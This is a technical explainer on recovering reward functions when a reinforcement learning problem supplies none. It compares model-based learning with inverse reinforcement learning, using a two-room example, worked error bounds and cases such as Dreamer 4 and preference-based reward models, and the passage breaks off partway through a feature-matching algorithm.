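# Recovering a reward function when none is given: model-based and inverse reinforcement learning compared

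## What it means for a problem to supply no reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At each step the program, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and then receives a number, the reward. Over many steps it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The method requires a reward, but many problems do not come with one. For example, no instrument in a car scores how well it is being driven.

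Two approaches often come up as remedies, and they address different problems. Model-based reinforcement learning builds a model of how the environment responds to actions, then uses the model to choose actions or to practise them. The model can also predict reward, but only if there is some evidence about the reward to fit. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recordings of someone who already does the task well, and looks for a reward that would account for what that person did.

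### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, a list of five things:

M = (S, A, P, r, γ)

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function r(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

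A policy is a rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action in each state:

π(a | s)

An agent that follows a policy produces a run, a sequence of states and actions. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The goal is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return. A state's value is the expected return from that state onwards, which can be high even when the immediate reward is low.

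Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run never ends, and it favours getting to the reward sooner. With γ = 0.99, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84. With γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next reward. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the run stops at each step, which gives a rule of thumb for how far ahead the policy looks, the effective horizon:

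1 / (1 − γ)

That is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 steps for γ = 0.9.

An example with two rooms, A and B, shows most of what can go wrong. In either room the agent can stay or move to the other, and both actions always work. Each step spent in A gives a reward of 0 and each step spent in B gives a reward of 1, whatever the action, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to move out of A and then stay in B. Starting in B, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Starting in A, the first step gives no reward and the later steps contribute 0.9 × 10, so the return is 9. An agent that stays in A forever has a return of 0.

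### Three ways for a reward to be missing

"No reward" can mean at least three things, and the remedy depends on which.

In the mildest case, nobody has a formula for the reward, but its values can still be observed. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) includes an exercise of this kind. A shop can store up to five widgets, and each day the owner orders none, two or four more. The student learns an ordering policy using only three years of records of stock levels, orders and daily net profit. The exercise explains afterwards how price, rent, storage and ordering costs combine into the profit. The formula isn't needed to learn the policy because the records already give each day's profit, which is the reward. Problems with late or infrequent rewards also belong in this category. In chess, the player receives a reward only at the end of the game, which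 makes it hard to tell which moves earned it.

In the second situation, the problem supplies no reward values, but people know something about what they want. Driving is the standard example. Abbeel and Ng chose it in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) because drivers trade off many aims and would struggle to write the trade-off down. In The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), Jordan Alexander explains that a designer would have to list every behaviour that matters and give each a weight, down to how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Most drivers can't do that, but a recording of their driving is evidence about the weights.

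People can also provide this sort of evidence without demonstrating the task. Someone who cannot do a backflip can still watch two attempts by a simulated robot and pick the better one. Alexander makes the same point about running, since it is easy to see whether a simulated body runs properly but almost impossible to specify by hand the control signals that would make it run. A judge doesn't have to be able to do the task, as a demonstrator does, but only to recognise when it has been done. People can also supply examples of success, such as a picture of the finished job, and a designer can then define the reward as similarity to the picture. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) makes a related distinction between inverse reinforcement learning, which explains behaviour through rewards, and models that score progress or completion directly from observations. A designer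 can use such a score to assess a policy that does the task quite differently from the demonstrator.

In the third situation, the agent has only an environment in which it can act and record what happens. A robot in an empty office block can learn which doors open and where the corridors lead, but nothing in the building makes one corridor better than another. The robot can still explore deliberately to prepare for any reward that someone supplies later (reward-free exploration).

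### What counts as the "model"

The word "model" causes much of the confusion about which of these situations model-based learning can handle. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, defines the field as methods that use a known or learned model and also learn a policy or a value function. It describes learning the dynamics as the crucial first step of most such methods. Other works also include the reward in the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the learned model as a pair, one part for transitions and one for rewards. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) similarly has world models, the common name for large neural models of the dynamics, output the next observation and a reward. *Reinforcement Learning* is inconsistent, since its text on model-based methods has the agent learn both the transition and reward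 functions, but its summary table lists only the transition probabilities.

*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) uses "model-based" in another sense, for problems where the reward and transition probabilities are already available, at least approximately, and so need not be learned. By contrast, *RENEW* (2026), which is about repairing world models with human preferences, notes that such models may predict rewards but covers only the dynamics.

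An agent that learns a model, including the reward function, learns to predict rewards from examples it has been given. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes both parts of this as ordinary supervised learning, with density estimation used to predict the distribution of next states and regression used to predict the reward. Regression needs target values. The environment provides a target for the next state at every step by moving to that state, but there is a target for the reward only if something supplies a numerical reward.

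With few enough states to fit in a table, the arithmetic is plain. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps a count C of how often each action in each state led to each next state, and a running sum of the rewards received. Writing P̂ and r̂ for the learned dynamics and the learned reward, the estimates are

P̂(s′ | s, a) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a)

r̂(s, a) = Sum(s, a) / C(s, a)

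where C(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s. Both estimates converge on the truth as the data grow. Delete the reward column from the data, however, and the first line still works while the second has nothing to add up. The programmer can put in a default, and some algorithms do. R-MAX, which the survey also describes, assigns the maximum reward to every state and action until the agent has tried that pair often enough to use the average. Without any recorded rewards the default would never give way to anything.

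The general planning recipe in Gammelli and colleagues has the same gap in a less visible place. Their first step collects states, actions, rewards and next states. The second fits the dynamics by minimising the error in the predicted next state, and makes no use of the rewards. In the fuller version of the recipe, the planner then scores candidate plans with a reward function R, which it must already have. (When they turn to practising a policy on model-generated data, a footnote allows the agent to learn the next state, the reward or both.)

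### Why transitions alone leave the reward open

Better algorithms or more data would not close this gap. The reason lies in the formula for the probability of a run, which Gammelli and colleagues write as

p(run) = p₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states. The reward function r does not occur in it. Statisticians judge a hypothesis by its likelihood, the probability it assigns to the data, and here every reward function assigns the same probability to the same record of transitions. The likelihood is flat. By Bayes' rule, whatever someone believed about the reward before seeing the record, they should believe exactly the same afterwards.

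Suppose the agent in the two rooms tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to stay or move, and records a million transitions. Given the starting room, any particular record has probability ½ multiplied by itself a million times. This probability is the same whether the reward is 1 in B and 0 in A, 1 in A and 0 in B, or 0 in both. The record does determine the dynamics, and four transitions would have been enough, one for each action in each room, because the outcomes are certain. But it gives no information about the reward, so the agent can only guess. If it guesses the reverse of the true reward, its best policy is to stay in A, which earns a true return of 0 from a start where 9 was available.

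One noiseless reading of the reward in each of the two rooms would determine the whole reward function, provided that the reward depends only on the room. When the record includes rewards, as in the version of the formula in *Reinforcement Learning*, each step adds a factor to the likelihood, the probability of the observed reward given the state, the action and the next state. That factor depends on the reward function, so the likelihood is no longer flat.

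One apparent exception to this argument is a video game whose score appears on the screen, so that a record of states alone includes it. Those transitions do carry labels, but someone still has to decide that the agent should maximise the score.

### What inverse reinforcement learning adds

The flat likelihood depends on the actions being chosen without regard to the reward, as they are when a coin flip decides them. When a person wants to be in room B, their choices depend on the reward, and inverse reinforcement learning uses that dependence to infer the reward.

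Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) formalises it as a Markov decision process with the reward removed, plus a set of runs by an expert. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts Ng and Russell's two motives, which were to model how humans and animals learn and to give an artificial agent a reward that it can pursue by itself. Gammelli and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly to explain why an agent should not just copy the expert's actions. A copied rule such as "turn right here" doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited, but a learned preference for faster roads with fewer stop signs still applies.

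The method replaces the policy factor π(a | s) in the formula with one that depends on r. A common choice is the soft-optimal demonstrator, who picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value, so better actions are more likely but not certain. In room A, moving is worth 9, while staying for one step and then behaving optimally is worth 8.1. A soft-optimal demonstrator therefore moves with probability e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁸·¹), about 0.71. The probability would be 0.5 if neither room gave any reward, and about 0.29 under the reversed reward. One observed move from A to B now favours the true reward over the reversed one by roughly 2.5 to 1.

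This inference depends on the assumption that the demonstrator is pursuing the reward. If the person were pacing at random, the same calculation would still count each arrival in B as evidence that B is rewarding. Even if the demonstrator does pursue the reward, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so much of the reward remains undetermined.

The calculation also needed the dynamics, because we can work out that moving is worth 9 only if we know where it leads. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), therefore state the problem as learning the reward given both the dynamics and the expert's behaviour.

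### Two separate choices

Whether to learn a dynamics model is one decision, and where to get evidence about the reward is another. Crossing them gives six cases:

| Source of reward evidence | No dynamics model learned | Dynamics model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward numbers | Model-free learning: the agent learns values or a policy directly from experience | Standard model-based learning, with the reward fitted by regression |
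| Demonstrations, comparisons or examples of success | Inverse reinforcement learning with known dynamics, or a reward model fitted to human judgements | Both approaches combined |
| None | No task to learn | A dynamics model with no reward to plan for |

The widget shop belongs in the top row, in either column. A driving problem belongs in the middle row, and its column depends on whether a good enough simulator already exists. If none does, the demonstrations can be used to learn both the dynamics and the reward, because a recording of a person driving contains transitions as well as choices. They cover the dynamics unevenly, though. Someone who walks from A to B in the building and stays there shows what moving does in A and what staying does in B, but not what staying does in A or what moving does in B.

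## Fitting a reward inside a model-based learner

A model-based learner that has to fit its own reward usually goes through five steps:

1. Collect transitions from the environment.
2. Fit a dynamics model P̂ to them.
3. Obtain reward labels for some states, actions or whole runs.
4. Fit a reward model r̂ to the labels.
5. Train a policy on imagined rollouts, which P̂ generates and r̂ scores.

Only some of the transitions need labels. A team can record millions of transitions cheaply and pay for labels on just a few hundred short clips. Much of the practical interest is in where to get those labels and how many to buy.

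### Collecting transitions before anyone has chosen a reward

In the two rooms, an agent that chooses actions by coin flip soon tries every action in every state, but in a larger environment a random agent can take exponentially long to reach a distant corner. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) asked how an agent should explore if it will receive its reward function only later. In their exploration phase, the agent acts and records transitions but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from the recorded data, without acting again.

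For each state and time step, their algorithm assigns a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, then runs a standard learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It then runs policies drawn at random from all those it has found, records the results and estimates P̂ by counting transitions. It ignores states that no policy visits with more than a tiny probability, because they can add very little to any policy's return.

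With S states, A actions and H steps per run, the number of runs needed to get within ε of the best return is of order

S²A · poly(H) / ε²

where poly(H) is some power of H. After that the agent can plan for any number of reward functions without collecting more data. Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do with fewer than about S²AH²/ε² runs in the worst case. An agent that knows its reward from the start needs only about SAH²/ε², so preparing for every possible reward costs an extra factor of S. The reason is roughly that an agent with one reward only has to know how good the next state will be on average, while an agent preparing for all of them has to know the whole distribution over next states. In a building with 1,000 rooms that could mean a thousand times as many runs.

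Zhang, Du and Ji (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the count to about S²A/ε², with only a logarithmic dependence on the task length H, when the dynamics stay the same throughout a run and the total reward is at most 1.

Somebody still has to supply the reward for the planning phase, or the environment has to reveal it along the way. (In that second case, as Jin and colleagues point out, visits frequent enough to learn the transitions are also frequent enough to learn the reward.)

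Going state by state is impractical when the states are camera images, so agents with large models usually explore using a curiosity bonus. In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) trained a car this way in the CARLA driving simulator. Several small networks each predict the model's next state, and the bonus is the variance among their predictions. The agent drives towards situations where the predictions differ, mostly ones it has rarely encountered. It did this for 500,000 steps in one simulated town, with no task reward computed or stored.

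The agent maximises this bonus as it would a reward, but the bonus measures how poorly the model predicts the dynamics, and it shrinks as the model improves. It contains no information about whether the car should stay in its lane. Khanzada and Kwon therefore wrote the rewards for lane following and collision avoidance by hand, with weights for progress, speed, lane keeping and crashes. The crash penalty was 30 in one task and 80 in the other. The agent then had 10,000 further steps to learn each task. During these steps the dynamics model was frozen, and a new reward head, a small output network, predicted the reward from the model's internal state.

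Curiosity can also be dangerous outside a simulator, since an agent that seeks novel situations may drive a car off the road. People can collect the transitions instead. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) paid contractors to steer an agent around a simulated arena and told them to explore it thoroughly rather than simply do the task.

### Fitting the dynamics model

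When the input is images, an encoder network compresses each frame into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one, the action and a memory of what came before. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces an imagined rollout. A decoder can turn the rollout's latent states back into pictures for people to look at. Small errors build up over a rollout, so Rahtz and colleagues trained their model to reduce its errors several steps ahead, which kept long rollouts coherent.

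Training the world model needs no reward, but it affects whether anyone can add one later. Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, trained a model of the game Flappy Bird only to assign high probability to the frames that came next. They then froze it and trained small networks to predict the reward and the end of the game from its internal features. A planner using these predictions passed 100 pipes in all ten test games. The same planner never passed more than one pipe with two comparison models, which had been trained to minimise squared error in the latent state. The comparison models may have predicted the game badly, or their features may have lost the details on which the reward depends, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

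### Logged rewards: Dreamer 4

The easiest labels to obtain are those already in the records. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that shows how much an agent can learn from them. Its task was to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. Obtaining diamonds takes an experienced human player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 was trained on 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, recorded for an earlier OpenAI project.

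Training had three phases. In the first, the dynamics model learned to predict video from past frames and actions. In the second, Hafner and colleagues gave the model each recording's task as an input and added two heads, a policy head that learned to imitate the contractors' actions and a reward head that learned to predict the logged rewards. In the third, the policy was trained on rollouts generated by the dynamics model. The reward head scored the generated frames, and a value head estimated the rewards beyond the end of each rollout. The policy was then shifted towards actions that did better than expected, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitated behaviour.

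The reward labels came from game events stored with the recordings, such as mining a log or crafting a pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues turned these events into 20 tasks, each with a reward at the moment of success and none otherwise. Successes are rare, so half of the training sequences came from stretches of play that completed one of the tasks. The dynamics model trained only on the other half, a uniform sample, because training on so many successes would have made its predictions too optimistic.

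The agent then played 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which it obtained each item, before and after practice in imagination.

| Item | Imitation only | After imagination training |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.7 |

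Imagination training made little difference to the early items but a large difference to the iron tools. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes in the episodes where the agent made one. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds after training only on recorded data, though only in about seven episodes.

But people supplied more than the event log. During play the agent worked through a fixed list of 25 prompts, from mining logs to mining diamonds. Its discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, about 17 seconds of play, so a reward for the diamond alone would carry almost no weight at the start of an episode. The designers used their knowledge of Minecraft to choose the intermediate goals.

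A shortage of recorded actions limited the model much less. When Hafner and colleagues kept all the video but only 100 hours of recorded actions, the model retained 85% of its ability to predict the effects of actions by one measure of image quality and 100% by another. A learner could therefore get most of its dynamics from ordinary video. The event log is harder to replace, because nothing in a kitchen records when someone finishes washing up.

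### Success classifiers and goal images

When there is no log, a demonstration still provides some information about success because it normally ends with the task done. A designer can train a classifier to recognise when the task is done and use its output as the reward.

In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) trained such a classifier on latent states, treating those after task completion as positive examples and all others as negative. The only extra label each demonstration needs is the time of completion. They used the classifier to improve a robot policy entirely in imagination, and average success on eight simulated manipulation tasks rose from 63.7% to 74.8%.

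Errors in the classifier limit the policy's performance. *DiWA* (2025), an earlier system of this kind, was compared with a variant that computes the reward from decoded details of the scene instead of using the classifier. The variant's reward was more accurate and gave better policies.

Good demonstrations contain few near misses, so a classifier trained only on them may give a high score to a gripper hovering beside the cup. *World4RL* (2025) therefore adds attempts by the partly trained policy to the training set, because that policy visits the states that matter during later practice. *GroundedDream* (2026) takes its labels from the outcomes of attempts and the time of first success. Both approaches take more work than labeling existing demonstrations, because someone has to run the robot and record what happened. The labels also don't carry over easily between tasks, and *GroundedDream*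 uses a separate classifier for each real-robot task.

A picture of the finished job is cheaper still. The designer encodes it as a latent state z_goal and scores each imagined state z by its closeness to it:

r̂(z) = −‖z − z_goal‖²

*Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes a reward of this form for tasks such as stacking one block on another. The reward gives feedback at every step, unlike a classifier that gives it only at the end, and requires one photograph per goal.

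The distance counts every difference between the two latent states, even those irrelevant to the task. A change in the lighting could affect it more than a change in the block's position. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by also training their model to predict which action had led from one state to the next, which makes the latent state more sensitive to things the agent can affect. They then used the distance to choose among 50 candidate plans for putting a mug on a plate in each of 50 scenes. The chosen plan succeeded in 46% of scenes, against 33% and 23% for two other latent models. This is a clear improvement, but the reward is still rough, since the chosen plan failed in more than half the scenes.

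A picture also shows only the end of the task. For example, a photograph of a car parked at its destination doesn't show how fast the car is allowed to drive on the way.

### People judging imagined behaviour

People can supply what a goal image leaves out. With a dynamics model, they can do so without putting anyone at risk, because they watch and judge simulated behaviour, including crashes.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced a method of this kind, ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. A user labels each imagined transition as good, unsafe or neutral. Each class c has a fixed reward R_c, and the reward model is a classifier that weights these by its estimated probabilities:

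r̂(s, a, s′) = Σ p(c | s, a, s′) × R_c

Because the user's time is limited, ReQueST constructs the most informative behaviour to ask about. Some queries maximise the disagreement among several copies of the classifier, and some are as different as possible from earlier queries. Others maximise the predicted reward, to find behaviour that the classifier wrongly scores as good, or minimise it, to collect examples of dangerous behaviour. The search also favours runs to which the dynamics model assigns high probability, so that the user can make sense of them.

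In a simple navigation task, the resulting agent never entered an unsafe state, while agents trained with the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. However, Reddy and colleagues used simulated users whose answers came from a programmed reward.

Rahtz and colleagues repeated the exercise with real people and a three-dimensional arena, where the agent had to eat apples without falling off the edge. Instead of choosing classes, a contractor drew a curve under each clip, rating every moment from −1 to 1. The dynamics model took 160 person-hours of exploration, while the reward model took 10 hours of drawing, for 700 clips. The agent ate two of the three apples on average. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls in total than training a standard learner with access to the true reward, and the contractors caused most of those falls while exploring.

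Labels can also easily reward the wrong behavior. Under the instructions, the contractors drew higher values the closer the agent came to an apple, so the best policy under those labels was to walk up to an apple and stand there. Rahtz and colleagues had to add a programmed bonus of 100 whenever a nearby apple suddenly disappeared.

ReQueST's search for good queries is slow, and the user has to wait while it runs. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, replaced the search with a person. In their system, DROPJ, the user drives a car inside the dynamics model for a few minutes with the arrow keys, and deliberately makes some mistakes. The system cuts these drives into clips, shows them in pairs and asks which is better. The reward model then has to explain the answers. If R̂₁ and R̂₂ are the sums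 of predicted rewards over the two clips, the predicted probability that the user prefers clip 1 is

e^R̂₁ / (e^R̂₁ + e^R̂₂)

which is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Training adjusts r̂ to bring this probability close to the recorded answer.

In DROPJ, the user also says whether each clip is safe. If clip 1 is safe and clip 2 is not, the target probability can be set at 1. If both are safe and the user prefers clip 1 for its speed, the target can be 0.75. A target of 0.75 is met exactly when R̂₁ exceeds R̂₂ by ln 3, about 1.1, but no finite gap reaches a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart. In experiments with real users, letting a person generate the clips considerably reduced the computation needed, and the safety answers could make the deployed agent safer, though sometimes slower.

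In all these methods, the imagined clip may be physically impossible. *RENEW* gives the example of two routes through a maze, one of seven steps and one of three that passes through a wall. A person asked which route is better at reaching the goal may well choose the shorter one, and training on that label then rewards an error in the dynamics model. The remedy in *RENEW* is to ask which clip is more realistic and use the answers to correct the dynamics. Learning simple dynamics from scratch this way took about a million comparisons to match 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer. With 1,600 comparisons, aimed at the places where the model was least certain, its accuracy in a ten-by-ten maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. In the from-scratch tests, a program with access to the true dynamics gave the answers, so learning from people, who make mistakes, would take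 even more comparisons.

### From the two models to a policy

The choice of input matters most when fitting r̂ to the labels. During practice, the reward model will score imagined states, which are blurrier than real ones and sometimes systematically wrong. Rahtz et al. and Kazantzidis et al. avoid a mismatch between these states and the training inputs by collecting labels on imagined clips.

The two models can then produce behaviour in two ways. Dreamer 4 trains a policy, which is slow to learn but quick to use. The agent of Rahtz and colleagues instead plans during the task. It simulates 128 random sequences of 100 actions, adds up the predicted rewards for each, carries out the first 50 actions of the best sequence and then plans again. This needs no further training, but the agent has to repeat the search throughout the task.

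Both depend on the dynamics model being accurate enough, because a policy or planner can exploit errors in either model. Tharwat and colleagues checked the dynamics model by training one policy to imitate real demonstrations and another to imitate the model's versions of the same demonstrations. For one general-purpose robot model, the second policy did far worse, so they trained policies for new tasks in the environment rather than inside that model.

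### How much error in the return to expect

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for dividing a fixed budget between transitions and labels. It derives the rule from how much each kind of error can distort a policy's return.

Let ε_rew be the largest error of r̂ in any state and action, and ε_dyn the largest error of the learned dynamics in predicting the next state. The result also uses three constants that measure sensitivity. L_f is the most that the next state can change per unit of change in the current state and action, L_r is the same for the reward, and L_π is the most that the policy's action can change per unit of change in the state. For deterministic dynamics, the difference between a policy's true return and its return under the two learned models is at most

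ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

The reward term is at most ε_rew times the effective horizon, because it is the discounted sum of per-step errors that are each at most ε_rew.

The dynamics term is larger because errors in the state compound. After one step, the imagined state is off by up to ε_dyn. On the next step, that gap is multiplied by up to L_f(1 + L_π), since the policy also reacts to the wrong state, and the model adds a new error of up to ε_dyn. Each gap changes the reward by up to L_r(1 + L_π) times its size.

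With γ = 0.9, L_f = L_π = 0.5, L_r = 1, a reward error of 0.05 and a dynamics error of 0.01, the reward term is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. In the dynamics term, γL_f(1 + L_π) = 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.675, so the dynamics error is multiplied by 1.35 / (0.1 × 0.325), or about 41.5, which gives 0.415. The two returns therefore differ by at most 0.915. The dynamics error is a fifth the size of the reward error but adds nearly as much to this bound.

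The bound is sensitive to L_f. Raising L_f from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the dynamics term from 0.415 to about 2.45. At 0.75, γL_f(1 + L_π) exceeds 1 and the bound no longer applies. The bound therefore excludes many ordinary environments, in which small differences between states don't fade.

Timor and colleagues tested the bound in 525 configurations of small artificial problems. It held in all of them, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual difference. If the example above were typical, its bound of 0.915 would correspond to an actual difference of about 0.014. The bound was almost exact in a few configurations, so dividing it by 65 is not a reliable way to estimate the difference. It is more useful for understanding which error matters and why than for predicting a particular agent's return.

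### Splitting the budget

The other ingredient is how quickly each error falls as the data grow. In a small synthetic control problem, Timor and colleagues fitted the errors, measured as average squared errors, with power laws:

dynamics error ∝ N_dyn^(−0.11)

reward error ∝ N_rew^(−0.96)

N_dyn is the number of transitions and N_rew is the number of labels. Ten times as many labels cut the reward error by a factor of about 9, while ten times as many transitions cut the dynamics error by less than a quarter. Halving the dynamics error would take over 500 times as many transitions. This is likely because a reward is a single number, while the next state consists of many. The exact exponents are specific to that problem and those networks.

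At the best split, the last pound spent on transitions reduces the bound by as much as the last pound spent on labels. If α and β are the exponents for dynamics and reward, and c_dyn and c_rew the prices of one transition and one label, this gives

N_dyn / N_rew = (α / β) × (c_rew / c_dyn) × (ε_dyn / ε_rew) × γL_r(1 + L_π) / [1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)]

In terms of money, the rule is to spend on transitions and labels in proportion to each one's exponent times its term in the bound. If the errors in the worked example were those at the best split, the ratio of spending on transitions to spending on labels would be 0.11 × 0.415 to 0.96 × 0.5, or roughly 1 to 10. Most of the money would go on labels because they still reduce the error quickly.

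As the budget grows, the reward error soon becomes negligible while the dynamics error hardly moves, so the larger share shifts to transitions. Rahtz and colleagues spent 160 hours on transitions and 10 on labels, which fits this pattern. They also needed the transitions to make the imagined clips look good enough for people to judge, which the formula doesn't account for.

The rule is more reliable for deciding which kind of data to add than for setting the exact ratio. In one set of tests using the bound's sensitivity constants, it overstated the best ratio of transitions to labels by a median factor of about 2,000. Replacing the constants with sensitivities measured on the problem itself brought the predictions close to the truth, but Timor and colleagues acknowledge that such measurements may be impractical at scale. A team can get much of the benefit by plotting both errors against the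 amount of data and collecting more of whichever kind still reduces the error in the return.

### Noisy labels and biased labels

A budget can also go towards fewer, more careful labels or more numerous, sloppier ones. The answer depends on the kind of mistake.

Suppose the labels for the two rooms have random errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One label per room can't reliably tell the rooms apart, since their true rewards differ by only 1. The average of 100 labels per room has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is small enough to do so. Suppose instead that every label for room A is 1.5 too high, perhaps because the annotators prefer how it looks. However many labels the team collects, the averages will approach 1.5 for A and 1 for B. The best policy under these labels stays in A and earns a true return of 0.

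Timor and colleagues proved the corresponding result for REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more probable in proportion to the return that followed them. If the noise has zero mean and is independent from step to step, the expected policy update is the same as with perfect rewards. The noise adds variance to the updates, but this added variance is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts. A bias b(s, a) changes the expected update, so the policy is trained to maximize the true return plus the expected total of b. More rollouts make the updates steadier but don't remove the bias. A constant bias is harmless when all runs have the same length, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return.

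When label noise has zero mean, buying fewer, more careful labels is better than buying a larger number of cheaper ones only if doubling the price of a label more than halves its variance. Averaging several people's answers for each label is neither better nor worse than buying more single labels, because three annotators cost three times as much and cut the variance to a third.

The theorem assumes new, independent noise each time the policy receives a reward, but a fitted reward model doesn't meet this assumption. It is trained on a fixed set of labels and then frozen, so any noise it has learned from them produces the same error in every rollout that visits the same state. For the policy, this error is a bias that more labels will reduce but more imagined rollouts won't.

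## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Without reward labels, inverse reinforcement learning can infer a reward from demonstrations, but many different rewards usually explain the same behavior. In the two-room example, someone who always goes to B and stays there might be pursuing a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A, or 100 in B and 99 in A, or −3 in B and −8 in A. A reward of 0 everywhere also fits, because then no choice is worse than any other. The main methods differ in how they choose among these rewards or avoid having to choose.

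### The linear programme

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell started from the easiest case, in which the demonstrator acts optimally in every state and the learner has both the full policy and the dynamics. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write out the condition that a reward then has to meet. Let P* be the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's actions, P_a the table for some other action a, and I the identity matrix. For a reward that depends only on the state, the values of the states under the demonstrator's policy are

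v = r + γP*v, so v = (I − γP*)⁻¹ r

The demonstrator's action must lead to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those that any other action leads to:

(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a

In the two-room example, a demonstrator who always goes to B gives v(B) = 10r(B) and v(A) = r(A) + 9r(B), so the condition v(B) ≥ v(A) simplifies to r(B) ≥ r(A). Every constant reward, including the all-zero reward, satisfies this condition because it makes both sides equal, so recording more demonstrations cannot rule these rewards out.

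Ng and Russell added two preferences to break the tie. A good reward should make the demonstrator's action better than the next-best one by a wide margin, and it should be zero in most states. The programme therefore maximises

Σ (v after the demonstrator's action − v after the best alternative) − λ Σ |r(s)|

over all states s, subject to the condition above and to a limit r_max on the size of any reward. The weight λ sets how much sparsity counts. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly and without getting stuck on inferior answers.

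For the two rooms, the objective is 2(r(B) − r(A)) − λ(|r(A)| + |r(B)|). The solution is r_max in B and −r_max in A when λ is below 2, and zero in both rooms when λ is above 2. The demonstrations therefore determine only the sign of a nonzero reward, since the programmer sets its size by choosing r_max. Zhu and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind exists in general, and they recommend setting λ just below it to get the simplest nonzero reward.

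In their tests, under favorable conditions (a 16-by-16 grid with known dynamics and a complete optimal policy), the method took 1.65 seconds to find a reward whose best policy matched the demonstrator's in 94% of the squares. It works poorly when the demonstrator changes goals. An animal that fetches food and then returns to its nest may take opposite actions in the same place, and often only the zero reward is consistent with both. Zhu and colleagues handle this by cutting the recording where the goal changes and fitting a separate reward to each piece.

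### Matching features without finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng noticed that someone who wants a good policy may not need the right reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit something:

r(s) = w · φ(s)

If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weight vector w, a policy's return is w · μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature along a run. If a policy's totals lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its return is also within ε of the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights are, as long as w has length at most 1.

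Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature totals by averaging over the recordings, and start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε. Otherwise train the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

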